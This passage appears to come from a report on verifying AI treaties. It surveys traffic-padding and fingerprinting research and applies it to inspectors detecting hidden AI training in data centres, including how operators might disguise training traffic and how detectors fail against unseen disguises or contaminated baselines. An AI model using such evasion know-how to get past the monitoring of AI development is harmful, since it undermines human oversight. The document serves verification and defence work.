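If the operator refuses to lower the rate, the inspector could ask to send test data through the link. Meier and colleagues warn that an insider with access to computers at both ends could estimate the real load by sending packets and watching for delays or losses. The inspector's packets would fit on a link full of dummy data but not on one full of gradients. The operator's equipment might recognize the test and hold back real data to make room, but frequent, unannounced tests would then slow the training.

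### Constant rates by agreement

An honest operator has good reasons to want constant-rate links. These links hide its usage patterns from a foreign government that taps the cables between sites, and Cankaya lists those patterns among the secrets that the inspection equipment itself might leak.

Shaping the line from a tap to the inspector would protect the operator without weakening the evidence, because the tap has already recorded when the traffic passed. Shaping the link under inspection is a bigger concession, because the inspector gives up every timing check there and cannot later treat constant-rate traffic as suspicious. Protection against hidden training then depends on the permitted rate.

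The table below shows the trade-offs for an example link that needs 10 kilobytes a second for text and sometimes has to carry a one-second burst of images at 700 kilobytes a second. The servers in this example occasionally load a 140-gigabyte model.

| Permitted rate | Total per day | Dummy bytes per real byte | Longest wait in an image burst | Time to load the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB/s | 8.6 GB | 9 | 6 seconds | 16 days |
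| 0.5 MB/s | 43 GB | 49 | 0.4 seconds | 3.2 days |
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 99 | None | 1.6 days |
| 2 GB/s | 173 TB | About 200,000 | None | 70 seconds |

A rate of 0.5 megabytes a second would suit this service. People waiting for an image wouldn't notice the 0.4-second delay, and the padding would use 0.004 per cent of a 100-gigabit link. The rate also stays within Sarbakysh and Moskvin's allowance of two gigabytes an hour, which one megabyte a second would exceed. With any rate low enough to be useful, the operator would have to load models by a separate route, such as the trusted server Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

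The parties should fix the rate for each link and direction before the operator starts shaping. The inspector can then measure it with a tap outside the shaper, without reading any content or trusting the operator's equipment, because the real traffic cannot exceed the measured total whatever the shaper does. Some interruptions will have innocent causes, so the agreement should say how the operator reports faults. For example, Hopps recommends a "circuit breaker" that shuts down a constant-rate tunnel when it keeps losing packets.

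The rate will have to rise as demand grows, but raising it whenever the service gets busier would reveal what shaping is meant to hide. Changing the rate on dates agreed in advance would reveal much less. These changes could be infrequent. Meier and colleagues found that one pattern of packet sizes stayed efficient for ten months of recorded internet traffic, although AI services may change faster.

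If an operator insists on a high rate, the parties could instead put a counter between the servers and the shaper and have it report only the daily total of real bytes. This would restore the volume check while hiding how use varies within each day. But both sides would have to trust the counter, which would be inside the operator's network and would need to identify which data were real.

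## What padding experiments on web, anonymity and chatbot traffic found

An observer of a constant-rate link learns little beyond its rate and how long it runs, but most padding is lighter. For more than a decade, researchers have measured what an observer can still infer from lightly padded traffic. Most of their experiments concern web browsing over encrypted connections, while fewer cover anonymous messaging and, since 2024, chatbots.

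### How a fingerprinting experiment works

Website fingerprinting uses the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic to infer which page someone is visiting. The observer watches the link between the user and the first machine that relays the traffic, for example from inside the user's internet provider. They can record each packet's timing, size and direction, but can't read or change the packet.

The observer first visits a list of pages many times over the same kind of connection and records the traffic of each visit, called a trace. The observer uses these labelled traces to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell categories apart, and then gives it traces of unknown visits. Accuracy is the share of those traces that the classifier assigns to the right page. Random guessing among 128 pages would score 0.8 per cent.

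In a closed-world experiment, the user visits only pages on the observer's list. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, say that researchers generally regard closed-world accuracy as an upper limit on what an attack could achieve in practice. In an open-world experiment, the user may visit any page, and researchers report precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of visits to listed pages that raise an alarm).

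To test a defence, researchers usually take recorded traces and change the sizes and times as the defence would. They then train and test the classifier on the altered traces, which assumes that the observer knows which defence the user has chosen. The defence has two drawbacks, the extra data it sends and the delay it adds.

### Why padding each packet failed

In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine countermeasures on two existing collections of traces recorded through encrypted tunnels, one covering 2,000 web pages and the other 775. In each trial they picked a number of pages at random and used 20 traces of each, 16 for training and 4 for testing. They repeated this until each experiment contained about 131,000 test traces.

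Two of the countermeasures added as many as 255 random bytes to each packet, as common encryption standards allow. Five others padded packets further, for example to the next power of two or to the full 1,500 bytes. The remaining two, direct target sampling and traffic morphing, split and padded packets so that their sizes followed the pattern of a different page.

None of the nine countermeasures worked well. With 128 pages from the smaller collection, the best classifier identified 98.9 per cent of unprotected visits. Direct target sampling gave the most protection, but it sent 66.5 per cent more data and only reduced accuracy to 81.8 per cent. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes sent 58.1 per cent more data and reduced accuracy to 89.8 per cent. Choosing one random amount of padding for a whole session sent only 7.1 per cent more and reduced accuracy to 91.6 per cent. Dyer and colleagues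 found almost no relation between a countermeasure's overhead and the protection it gave.

The main reason is that padding each packet barely disguises the total. If one page takes 100 kilobytes and another 300, adding 7 per cent gives 107 and 321, which are still easy to tell apart. Padding every packet to the same size also leaves the number of packets visible. To measure this leak, Dyer and colleagues built a classifier that used only the total bytes sent in each direction. Among 128 pages, it identified 80.1 per cent of unprotected visits, 62.7 per cent when every packet was padded to full size, and 41.2 per cent under direct target sampling. With only two candidate pages, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time against every countermeasure.

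The duration of a visit revealed less. A classifier that used only duration identified the correct page out of 128 about 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the traffic was padded, because none of the countermeasures changed the duration much.

Bursts were a third source of information. A burst is a run of packets in one direction between packets in the other, and it often corresponds to a single object on the page, such as an image. A simple classifier that combined bursts with total time and total bytes reached 80.2 per cent accuracy against direct target sampling. A more complicated classifier that also used individual packet sizes reached 81.8 per cent, so the fine detail that padding was designed to hide added little once traffic was padded.

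### BuFLO and its remaining leaks

Dyer and colleagues then tested a constant-rate scheme called BuFLO, which they expected to be wasteful. It shapes traffic in both directions and keeps sending for a minimum time even if the page has already loaded. Their heaviest setting sent 1,500 bytes every 20 milliseconds for at least 10 seconds. It reduced the best attack's accuracy at identifying a page from a set of 128 to about 5 per cent, but it increased the data sent by 419 per cent and added 1.2 seconds of delay.

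The remaining accuracy came from pages too large to finish within the 10-second minimum. This setting carries 75 kilobytes a second in each direction, or 750 kilobytes in that time. A 240-kilobyte page, about the median in the collection, finishes in about three seconds, and dummy packets cover the other seven. A 1.5-megabyte page takes 20 seconds, so the length of the connection reveals the page's approximate size.

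Reducing BuFLO's overhead made a page's loading time reveal more about which page it was. The lightest setting sent 1,000 bytes every 40 milliseconds with no minimum duration, and added 94 per cent more data. The classifier that used only duration was 27.3 per cent accurate against it, up from 9.9 per cent on unprotected traffic. At 25 kilobytes a second, a 240-kilobyte page takes about 10 seconds and a 480-kilobyte page about 19, a difference that would be small on a fast connection.

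These experiments were simulations that favoured both the observer and the defence. The observer knew the list of pages and had clean recordings, without browser caching or other simultaneous downloads. BuFLO kept perfectly regular intervals between packets, which would be difficult on real equipment.

### Tamaraw and a limit on any attacker

Testing a defence against today's best classifier doesn't show how well it will work against a better one. *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by assuming an ideal attacker, who can tell two pages apart unless the defence makes their traffic identical. Pages with identical traffic form a group, and the attacker can only guess within it. If visits are spread evenly over the pages, the attacker's average accuracy is the number of groups divided by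 the number of pages.

Their own scheme, Tamaraw, modifies BuFLO in two ways. It sends outgoing packets less often than incoming ones, because a browser receives far more than it sends. It also pads the number of packets in each direction up to the next multiple of a fixed number, such as 100, instead of padding for a minimum time. Pages with 230 and 290 incoming packets both end at 300, and if their outgoing counts also round to the same number, no attacker can tell them apart.

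Cai and colleagues compared the schemes on 800 popular pages. With about 199 per cent more data, BuFLO limited the ideal attacker's success rate to 41.5 per cent and Tamaraw limited it to 3.4 per cent, which corresponds to about 27 groups of pages. A heavier Tamaraw setting reduced the limit to 0.4 per cent but added 687 per cent more data. In a separate test on 100 pages, both schemes more than quadrupled page load times.

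Cai and colleagues also calculated the least extra data that any defence would need for a given level of protection. Any adequate defence must defeat an observer who looks only at total bytes, and it must send at least as much data as the page contains. The method that adds the least data is therefore to sort pages by size, divide the sorted list into groups, and pad every page to the size of the largest in its group.

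Suppose six pages have sizes of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 units, 39 in all. If they are padded in two groups, the three small pages grow to 3 units and the three large ones to 12, for a total of 45. That is 15 per cent more data, and an attacker guessing the page from its size is right a third of the time. To reduce the attacker to one guess in six, all the pages must grow to 12 units, which takes 85 per cent more data. Padding adds more data when the things being hidden are very different, which matters for activities as different as serving and pre-training.

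On the 800 pages, Tamaraw's 199 per cent was about 31 times the calculated minimum for the same protection, so the minimum was roughly 6 per cent. A real defence could hardly get that low, because the calculation assumes that the defence knows the size of every page in advance and that the observer ignores timing.

### Cheaper padding against stronger classifiers

Because Tor's cells are all the same size, observers rely on the order, timing and number of packets. Constant-rate schemes had too much overhead for Tor, so designers looked for lighter ones. WTF-PAD, published in 2015, detects unusually long pauses and fills some of them with dummy packets. It adds 64 per cent more data but no delay, and it worked against classifiers that used features chosen by people.

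In 2018 Sirinam and colleagues introduced Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network that learns which features matter. Given only the direction of each packet, in order, it identified 98.3 per cent of unprotected visits. It also defeated WTF-PAD, and such networks have since exceeded 90 per cent accuracy against that defence.

The Walkie-Talkie scheme pairs web pages and pads each one until both produce the same sequence of bursts, which was meant to guarantee that an observer would be right at most half the time. But a later neural network that also used packet times identified more than 90 per cent of visits, because the guarantee covered the order of the packets and not their timing.

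FRONT, from 2020, adds no delay and concentrates random padding at the start of each page load, a part of the traffic that classifiers had relied on heavily. By then designers had proposed many such schemes, and they had usually tested their own. In 2023 Mathews, Holland and colleagues tested nine recent low-overhead defences on the same data in *SoK*. Their dataset, BigEnough, contains traces collected over Tor from 95 websites, with ten pages of each site visited 20 times. Without a defence, the best classifier reached 95.1 per cent accuracy.

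Several defences proved much weaker than their designers had reported. DFD lengthens each burst by a random percentage. Its designers trained their classifiers on bursts lengthened by a fixed percentage and reported accuracies below 15 per cent. Mathews and colleagues trained on the same random range that DFD uses and reached 94.2 per cent. BANP adds disturbances designed to confuse neural networks, and its designers reported accuracies of 16 per cent or less. But every user of BANP needs a copy of the program that generates the disturbances, so an observer can get one too. A network trained on the program's output reached 89.6 per cent.

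Random padding also protects much less when the observer can generate more examples of it. Mathews and colleagues applied a defence many times to each recorded trace so the classifier could learn which features stayed the same. For HyWF, which splits a visit between two internet connections, this helped raise accuracy to 57 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent its designers had reported on other data.

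The table lists the extra data and delay each defence added and the accuracy attacks still achieved. Herrmann is the smaller collection used by Dyer and colleagues, Alexa is Cai and colleagues' list of popular pages, and Sirinam is the set of Tor traces collected for Deep Fingerprinting. Mathews and colleagues took the Sirinam figures from earlier studies.

| Defence | Data set | Extra data | Extra time | Accuracy left |
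|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pad per session | Herrmann, 128 pages | 7% | Not reported | 91.6% |
| All packets padded to 1,500 bytes | Herrmann, 128 pages | 58% | Not reported | 89.8% |
| Traffic morphing | Herrmann, 128 pages | 50% | Not reported | 88.7% |
| Direct target sampling | Herrmann, 128 pages | 67% | Not reported | 81.8% |
| BuFLO, lightest | Herrmann, 128 pages | 94% | 6.0 seconds | 27.3% |
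| BuFLO, heaviest | Herrmann, 128 pages | 419% | 1.2 seconds | About 5% |
| BuFLO | Alexa, 800 pages | 199% | Not reported | 41.5% (limit for any attacker) |
| Tamaraw | Alexa, 800 pages | 199% | Not reported | 3.4% (limit for any attacker) |
| Tamaraw, heavier | Alexa, 800 pages | 687% | Not reported | 0.4% (limit for any attacker) |
| BuFLO | Sirinam, 95 sites | 246% | 137% | 13.5% |
| Tamaraw | Sirinam, 95 sites | 328% | 242% | 16.8% |
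| WTF-PAD | Sirinam, 95 sites | 64% | None | 93.5% |
| Walkie-Talkie | Sirinam, 95 sites | 31% | 34% | 97.0% |
| DFD | BigEnough, 95 sites | 54% | None | 94.2% |
| BANP | BigEnough, 95 sites | 20% | 411% | 89.6% |
| FRONT | BigEnough, 95 sites | 48% | None | 81.8% |
| Spring | BigEnough, 95 sites | 93% | None | 80.0% |
| BiMorphing | BigEnough, 95 sites | 61% | None | 78–81% |
| Interspace | BigEnough, 95 sites | 98% | None | 76.1% |
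| HyWF | BigEnough, 95 sites | None | None | 56.8% |
| DynaFlow | BigEnough, 95 sites | 141% | 6% | 38.3% |
| TrafficSliver | Separate traces, same 95 sites | None | None | 5.4% |

Rows are comparable only within a data set. Tamaraw's figure is 16.8 per cent on 95 sites but 3.4 per cent on 800 pages, because with fewer candidates a group of lookalike pages is likely to be smaller, which makes the right page easier to guess. One classifier built for DynaFlow reached 71 per cent on Sirinam's traces and 18 per cent on BigEnough. The overhead figures also depend on the method of averaging. FRONT added 48 per cent to the combined traffic of all visits, but the average increase per visit was 339 per cent, because small pages received proportionally much more padding.

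TrafficSliver, which spreads each visit over five routes through Tor, has the best result in the table, but its 5.4 per cent applies to an observer who sees only one route. An observer who sees all five can reassemble the traffic. In a simulation on another data set, Mathews and colleagues reached about 41 per cent even from a single route.

In the open world, with thresholds set so that about 97 per cent of alarms were correct, the attacks still detected 71 per cent of visits to listed sites under FRONT and 69 per cent under Interspace, but only 4 per cent under DynaFlow.

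Classifiers have improved further since then. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists the strongest published results against older defences as 95.9 per cent for FRONT, 96.6 per cent for WTF-PAD and 25.3 per cent for Tamaraw.

### Which leaks came from timing and which from volume

Accuracy figures don't show which features identified a site, so Mathews and colleagues estimated how much information about the site each type of feature carried. Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes 6.57 bits, and unprotected traffic revealed nearly all of that information.

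Interspace, which adds random padding without delaying packets, hid the pace of the traffic fairly well. It cut the information in the number of packets per second from 6.6 bits to 1.7. Packet counts still carried 6.0 bits, compared with 6.2 without the defence, so most of what remained visible was the volume of traffic.

DynaFlow had nearly the opposite weakness. It sends at a constant rate but adjusts the rate from time to time to suit the page, which saves data. The features describing gaps between packets in the same direction fell to about 1.4 bits or less, but packets per second still carried 6.1 bits. The most effective classifier averaged the spacing over every 25 packets and tracked changes in the rate. The bit estimates are rough, since packet counts under FRONT came out slightly more informative than those of unprotected traffic.

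Attackers defeated the padding of individual packets by measuring total volume. They used timing to defeat Walkie-Talkie and weaken DynaFlow. BuFLO sends at a constant rate, so the duration of its traffic revealed the volume. The schemes that have held up against an observer who sees all the traffic fix the rate and round up the total volume. Tamaraw is the clearest example, but in these tests it needed roughly two to eight times the original data and made pages load several times more slowly.

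### Provable protection at a lower price

Cui and colleagues describe defence development as largely reactive, with designers responding to each new attack. A proven limit on attackers' success could end that cycle, but until recently the defences that had one either sent far too much data or protected only pages on a prepared list.

Khajavi and Wang tried to reduce Tamaraw's overhead while keeping a limit on how often any attacker could guess the page correctly. For each traffic pattern an observer might see, they work out which visits could have produced it. If 20 recorded visits would look the same after padding, and the most common page accounts for five of them, the best guess is that page, which is right 25 per cent of the time. The limit for the whole defence is the average of this figure over all the traffic it produces.

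The Adaptive Tamaraw defence first sorts recorded page loads into sets with similar traffic patterns, each containing loads from several pages. When a user opens a page, the defence starts with a cautious rate that suits any page. At a few fixed moments, a classifier tries to identify the page's set. If it succeeds, the defence switches once to a lower-overhead rate chosen for that set. All page loads that join a set switch at the same moment, so the timing doesn't distinguish them.

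In one strict configuration, tested on Sirinam's data, ordinary Tamaraw added an average of 258 per cent to the data sent and 199 per cent to the time taken. Adaptive Tamaraw cut this overhead to 223 and 135 per cent, but it used small sets, which give weaker protection. It saved less in a more balanced configuration that limits any attacker's accuracy to less than 50 per cent, where data overhead fell from 158 to 144 per cent and time overhead from 83 to 74 per cent. High-privacy settings bring this accuracy limit below 30 per cent.

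The savings were much larger for pages in the scheme's training collection. When Khajavi and Wang allowed only 10 per cent extra loading time, the scheme needed 52 percentage points less data than ordinary Tamaraw for these pages. For pages outside the collection, it saved only 2 to 7 points at various time limits. The classifier assigned known pages to the correct set in 81 per cent of cases and to the wrong set in 9 per cent, and made no choice in the rest. This is progress, but provable protection still means sending more than twice the original data in most of the settings they tested.

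Web standards offer much lighter padding. *HTTP/2* (Thomson and Benfield, 2022), the standard behind much web traffic, lets a sender add up to 255 bytes of padding to each frame of data, or about 1.6 per cent of a frame of the default maximum size, 16,384 bytes. According to the standard, random padding from a predictable range gives very little protection, which fits the result for random session padding in the 2012 tests. HTTP/2 can also interleave several objects on one connection, which blurs the boundaries between bursts but leaves the total amount of data unchanged. Dyer and colleagues suspected that defences built into browsers and web servers might do better than packet padding, because that software can request decoy objects or fetch real ones in pieces. But Cai and colleagues later reported that HTTPOS, a defence built this way, gave little protection against a classifier based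 on the order of packets.

### Dummy messages in anonymity networks

In anonymous messaging, the observer already knows who is online and wants to know who writes to whom. To hide this, the networks pass messages through relays called mixes, which hold messages from many senders and release them in a different order. Researchers usually assume a stronger observer than in website fingerprinting, one who watches every link.

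Das, Meiser and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymity Trilemma*, proved that no anonymity network can combine strong anonymity with both low delay and little dummy traffic. As a rough illustration of the trade-off, suppose that 1,000 users each send one message every 1,000 seconds, or one message a second in total. If each message spends up to 10 seconds in the network, an observer who sees one come out has about ten possible senders to consider. To raise this to a hundred, the network can hold messages for up to 100 seconds, or users can send nine dummy messages for every real one.

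Even a large crowd of possible senders gives less protection if an observer can watch many rounds of messages. *Statistical Disclosure Attacks* (Danezis, 2003) showed how to combine many observations that each reveal almost nothing. Suppose Bob receives an average of one message per round from other people, and Alice writes to him in half of the rounds in which she sends anything. Bob then averages 1.5 messages in rounds when Alice sends something and 1 in the others. His count varies by about one message from round to round, which hides the difference in any single round. Over 100 rounds, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 0.1, so the observer can detect the extra half message.

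Dummy messages slow this attack down. If random dummies bring Bob four more messages per round on average, his count varies by about 2.2 instead of 1, and the observer needs roughly 500 rounds to be as certain as before. In *Do Dummies Pay Off?*, Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2014) derived formulas for the observer's error when a mix releases messages at fixed times. The error depends on how users behave, how the mix works and how the dummies are distributed, and they used the formulas to find the best distribution for a given privacy goal. Random dummies increase the error, but the observer can reduce it by watching for longer. If Bob received the same number of messages in every round, the observer would learn nothing from the averages, but the network would have to fill every gap and delay every surplus message.

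### Encrypted chatbot conversations

Chatbots leak information in a way that web pages don't, because most of them send an answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the text of each message but not its length. If an answer begins "I am sorry" and each word is a token with its preceding space, the first three messages contain one, three and six characters of text, and their encrypted sizes differ accordingly.

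In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn such sequences of lengths back into sentences. The models accurately reconstructed 29 per cent of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55 per cent. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare began to add padding of random length to the messages. Padding of 16 bytes on average would add only about 6 per cent to the 250-byte messages that Cankaya assumed for streamed answers.

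Padding of this kind protects the wording much better than the topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers on the sizes and times of encrypted messages to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated conversations. They tested 28 language models, and for many of them the classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the subject, every conversation the classifier flagged would be a correct match for many models, although it would find only 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant ones.

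McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy messages. Each made the classifier less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft and other providers have since deployed such measures, including a field of random text in each streamed message.

Random padding changes the size of each message but not the number or timing of messages, so an observer can still count the tokens and measure how fast the model writes. Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths and reduces traffic, but the observer can still estimate the length of the answer from the number of groups. Grouping also delays the text. At 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, the user waits 0.1 to 1 second for each group of ten.

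Hiding an answer's length would require rounding it up, as Tamaraw does for web pages. The average answer in the year-long trace that Nixon and colleagues released has about 410 tokens. A service that padded every such answer to 2,000 tokens would send nearly five times as much data, and longer answers would still stand out.

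## How far those experiments apply to treaty inspection

In fingerprinting research, the attacker watches the traffic and the defender pads it. In a data-centre inspection, the inspector has the attacker's role and an operator suspected of cheating has the defender's, so a strong defence such as Tamaraw makes the inspector's job harder.

The accuracy figures do not transfer directly, because the two situations differ in most of their assumptions.

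| Assumption | Website fingerprinting | Treaty inspection | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of many pages did the user visit? | Is this pod training or serving? | Inspector |
| Length of observation | One page load, usually seconds | Weeks or months | Inspector |
| Access | One link, watched passively | Taps at several levels, site visits, interviews | Inspector |
| Power over the other side | None | Can ask questions, send test data and set rules | Inspector |
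| Control of equipment | The user runs a browser and depends on volunteers' relays | The operator runs both ends of each internal link | Operator |
| Budget for padding | Small | A state's budget, on links it already owns | Operator |
| Choice of activity | The website decides what a visit looks like | The operator chooses the training method and the declared service | Operator |
| Labelled examples | The observer can visit any page and record it | Few or no recordings of real cheating | Operator |

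### Where the inspector is better placed

Classification is generally easier when there are fewer possible answers. In *Online Website Fingerprinting* (2022), Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso tested a classifier on real users' traffic at a Tor exit relay, the last machine before the website, where the destination's domain name is visible. Accuracy exceeded 95 per cent when they monitored five popular sites, but stayed below 80 per cent with 25 sites and below 60 per cent with 100.

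Telling two classes apart can still be hard if one of them covers many different things. Cherubin and colleagues also had the classifier decide only whether a visit went to one of five monitored sites or to any other site. They scored it by average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds. On the best of ten randomly chosen sets of five sites, the classifier scored 0.52 out of a possible 1, and on seven of the sets it scored 0.11 or less. Serving is also a mixed class, since it includes chatbots, agents, image generators and batch jobs. The difference in traffic volume between ordinary pre-training and text serving helps the inspector more than having only two classes does, because it is far larger than the difference between most pairs of web pages. The difference is smaller for training that synchronizes infrequently.

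The length of a training run also helps the inspector, because the operator would have to keep up the disguise throughout, including during faults and restarts. An inspector who keeps the traffic records can later apply tests that did not exist when the traffic passed. The neural network that defeated WTF-PAD appeared three years after the defence, and a cheating operator has to allow for similar progress.

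Besides watching traffic, an inspector can send test data through a link, visit the building or ask for a lower padding rate. The agreement could also forbid dummy data on particular links, so that padding itself would be a violation. Traffic does not have to prove cheating on its own. Baker and colleagues describe other layers of verification, including staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work, and a suspicious link could be a reason to interview the engineers who run it.

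The inspector may also get a better position on the network. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, recorded traffic at a guard relay, the first machine a Tor user's traffic reaches. A guard can separate pages that load at the same time because it sees an identifier for each connection, whereas an internet provider sees them mixed together. But Tor can now split one visit over two routes, and a guard sees only its own. When visits were split and false alarms were held at 0.5 per cent, the classifier found 52 per cent of monitored visits. It found 88 per cent when the guard had a faster connection and so saw the main route. A guard's operator can't demand to see both routes, but a treaty could give inspectors taps on every link between pods.

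### Where the operator is better placed

The operator runs the machines at both ends of an internal link, whereas a defence for web users needs a cooperating relay, as Mathews and colleagues explain. The web defence also has to pad traffic as it happens, without knowing what the website will send next. In training, the model's design fixes the size of most transfers in advance. Cai and colleagues assumed this kind of foresight when they calculated their minimum overhead, which was far below Tamaraw's. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that an operator would face the overheads measured on Tor.

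The operator can also add more padding than Tor can. Mathews and colleagues doubt that Tor's developers and users would accept even the extra data that FRONT and Interspace send. Scher and Thiergart assume that violators will be well-resourced states. Such states would probably tolerate several times as much traffic on links they already own.

A Tor user has to download what the website sends, but a data-centre operator can choose a training method that communicates less. The operator can also claim to run a lawful service that uses a lot of bandwidth or that nobody has studied. The claim may be true, and published traces can't settle whether it is. The inspector could ask the operator to run the claimed service on a few pods under observation, then compare those recordings with traffic from the rest of the site.

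The lack of labelled examples may be the hardest problem. Shadbeh and colleagues' computers visited each monitored page at least 200 times to collect examples, but inspectors can't record a state's secret training runs in advance. They could train a classifier on simulated cheating, but it might perform poorly on real traffic. In Cherubin and colleagues' study, a classifier trained only on artificial visits had an average precision of 0.03 on real traffic, compared with 0.52 for one trained on real visits. Classifiers can also fail against disguises that their designers did not anticipate. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which uses readings from the chips, was 98 per cent accurate overall, but its detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one disguise missing from its training examples.

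An alternative is to record only honest work and flag whatever departs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on the current drawn by one GPU. His detector was given no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained it, including training disguised in five ways. But it depended entirely on the recordings of honest work. When a small amount of training got into them, the detector later missed hidden training and raised no alarms that would have revealed the fault. Testing the detector on known training exposed only some of these failures. An inspector who used the method on network traffic would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled data from the machines under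 inspection.

### Criticism of laboratory results

In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues questioned whether fingerprinting worked outside the laboratory, arguing that earlier experiments had given the observer unrealistic advantages. In those experiments, the user visited only pages on a short list, one at a time, with the same software and connection as the observer and on nearly the same date. The researchers removed these advantages one by one, using the home pages of 100 popular sites.

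Classifier accuracy fell below 50 per cent in less than ten days because the pages had changed. When a second page loaded in the background, accuracy fell from 77 per cent to about 10 per cent. A classifier trained in Leuven, Belgium, was 67 per cent accurate there but 9 per cent accurate in New York. One trained in Singapore fell only from 76 to 69 per cent in New York, probably because both machines were in the same company's data centres.

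All three problems also arise in treaty inspection. AI services change quickly, so a detector needs regular updating. Several jobs can share a pod or a link, as several pages can share a browser. A detector built on one company's cluster may fail on another with different chips and switches. The best source of reference recordings is therefore the operator's own machines, provided the inspector controls how the recordings are made. Cui and colleagues (2026) still list outdated classifiers and overlapping page loads among the open problems of fingerprinting.

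The short list of pages is a bigger problem. Juarez and colleagues tested their classifier on pages that three people had visited, many of them not on its list. For each person, it got 344 to 397 of 400 predictions wrong, partly because it always had to choose a listed page. Allowing it to give no answer when its confidence was low cut false positives by more than 63 per cent in their open-world tests. A traffic test with categories only for chatbots and pre-training would have the same fault, because AI companies also run research experiments, evaluations and data processing. The test should be able to return "unknown", which the inspector can treat as a reason to ask the operator.

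Realistic test data are rare. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, found that almost all of 28 earlier datasets came from automated browsers loading popular pages, without reflecting how often people visit each page. For comparison, they recorded 13.9 million real Tor connections. The median connection carried at most 10.5 kilobytes, and most did not carry a full web page. A real data centre probably has its own equivalents of these small connections, such as crashed jobs, restarts and half-loaded models, which a demonstration cluster would seldom produce.

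Average accuracy can also mislead. In one of Cherubin and colleagues' tests, overall accuracy was around 60 per cent, but the classifier missed more than three quarters of visits to 262 of the 307 sites. One popular, easily recognized site had raised the average. A training detector could likewise score well overall if most of its test cases were ordinary pre-training, yet miss the rarer kinds of training that a cheater would prefer.

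Shadbeh and colleagues reply that the criticism went too far. At an exit relay, an observer sees the domain but not the page, so Cherubin and colleagues had to treat every page of a site as one class. Shadbeh and colleagues trained a classifier on their own visits to particular pages, recorded at the guard relay where it would be used. Against real users' background traffic, it found 92.2 per cent of visits to monitored pages, and 95.6 per cent of its alarms were correct.

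The researchers showed that artificial examples can work if the observer records them at the right place and labels them precisely. They did not show that such examples would reveal real cheating, because the monitored visits in their test were also artificial, as if an inspector had tested a detector on cheating the inspector had staged. They also removed connections that did not look like full page loads, which left about 1 per cent of the background connections in one dataset and 0.1 per cent in another. They argue that a real observer could do the same, but an inspector can't ignore a pod just because its traffic looks odd.

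### Base rates and false alarms

Shadbeh and colleagues' figures apply when about one visit in 11 is to a monitored page. If only one in 100 were, roughly 70 per cent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. The proportion of visits that are to monitored pages, called the base rate, greatly affects what an inspector can conclude from an alarm.

Suppose that an inspector monitors 1,000 pods and that 10 of them are training in secret. A traffic test flags 95 per cent of cheating pods and, by mistake, 5 per cent of honest ones:

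10 cheating pods × 95% = 9.5 correct flags

990 honest pods × 5% = 49.5 false flags

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

The test flags about 59 pods, and about five out of six of them are honest. Juarez and colleagues found an extreme case of this in fingerprinting. Their classifier detected 80 per cent of visits to four monitored pages and raised false alarms on 2.6 per cent of other visits. If users were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In records of real browsing, 3.5 per cent of visits went to the monitored pages, and at that rate 53 per cent of alarms would be correct.

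An inspector can't look up a base rate for cheating, because it depends on what governments decide and on how likely they think they are to be caught. So it is better to calculate the result for several rates, as the table does for the same 1,000 pods. The last column shows the result if the inspector repeats the test once and pursues only pods flagged both times, assuming the two results are independent.

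| Cheating pods | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged pods that are cheating | The same share after two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | About 1 | 50 | 2% | 27% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 78% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 98% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. With 10 cheating pods, detecting all of them would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 16 to 17 per cent, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 28 per cent.

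A pod that passes the test is very probably not cheating. Of the 941 pods that the test does not flag, an average of 0.5 are cheating, or about one in 1,900. But this holds only if the test detects 95 per cent of cheating pods. If a disguise cut detection to 20 per cent, eight of the ten cheating pods would pass, and a pass would lower the chance that a pod is cheating only from 1 per cent to 0.84 per cent.

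A large training run needs several pods that exchange data, so inspectors can also check whether a flagged pod's partners are flagged. If flags fell at random on honest pods, about 5 per cent of a flagged honest pod's partners would also be flagged, compared with 95 per cent of a cheating pod's partners. A group of flagged pods that exchange data with each other therefore deserves attention first. It is not proof of cheating, because honest pods that run the same unusual service may also be flagged together.

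### What repeated observation changes

Suppose the inspector tests every pod daily for 30 days, and each day's errors are independent. A cheating pod would be flagged on about 28 or 29 days and an honest pod on about 1 or 2, so requiring at least 15 flags would separate them almost perfectly. Acting on any single flag would be much worse than testing for one day, because about 780 of the 990 honest pods would have at least one false alarm in the month.

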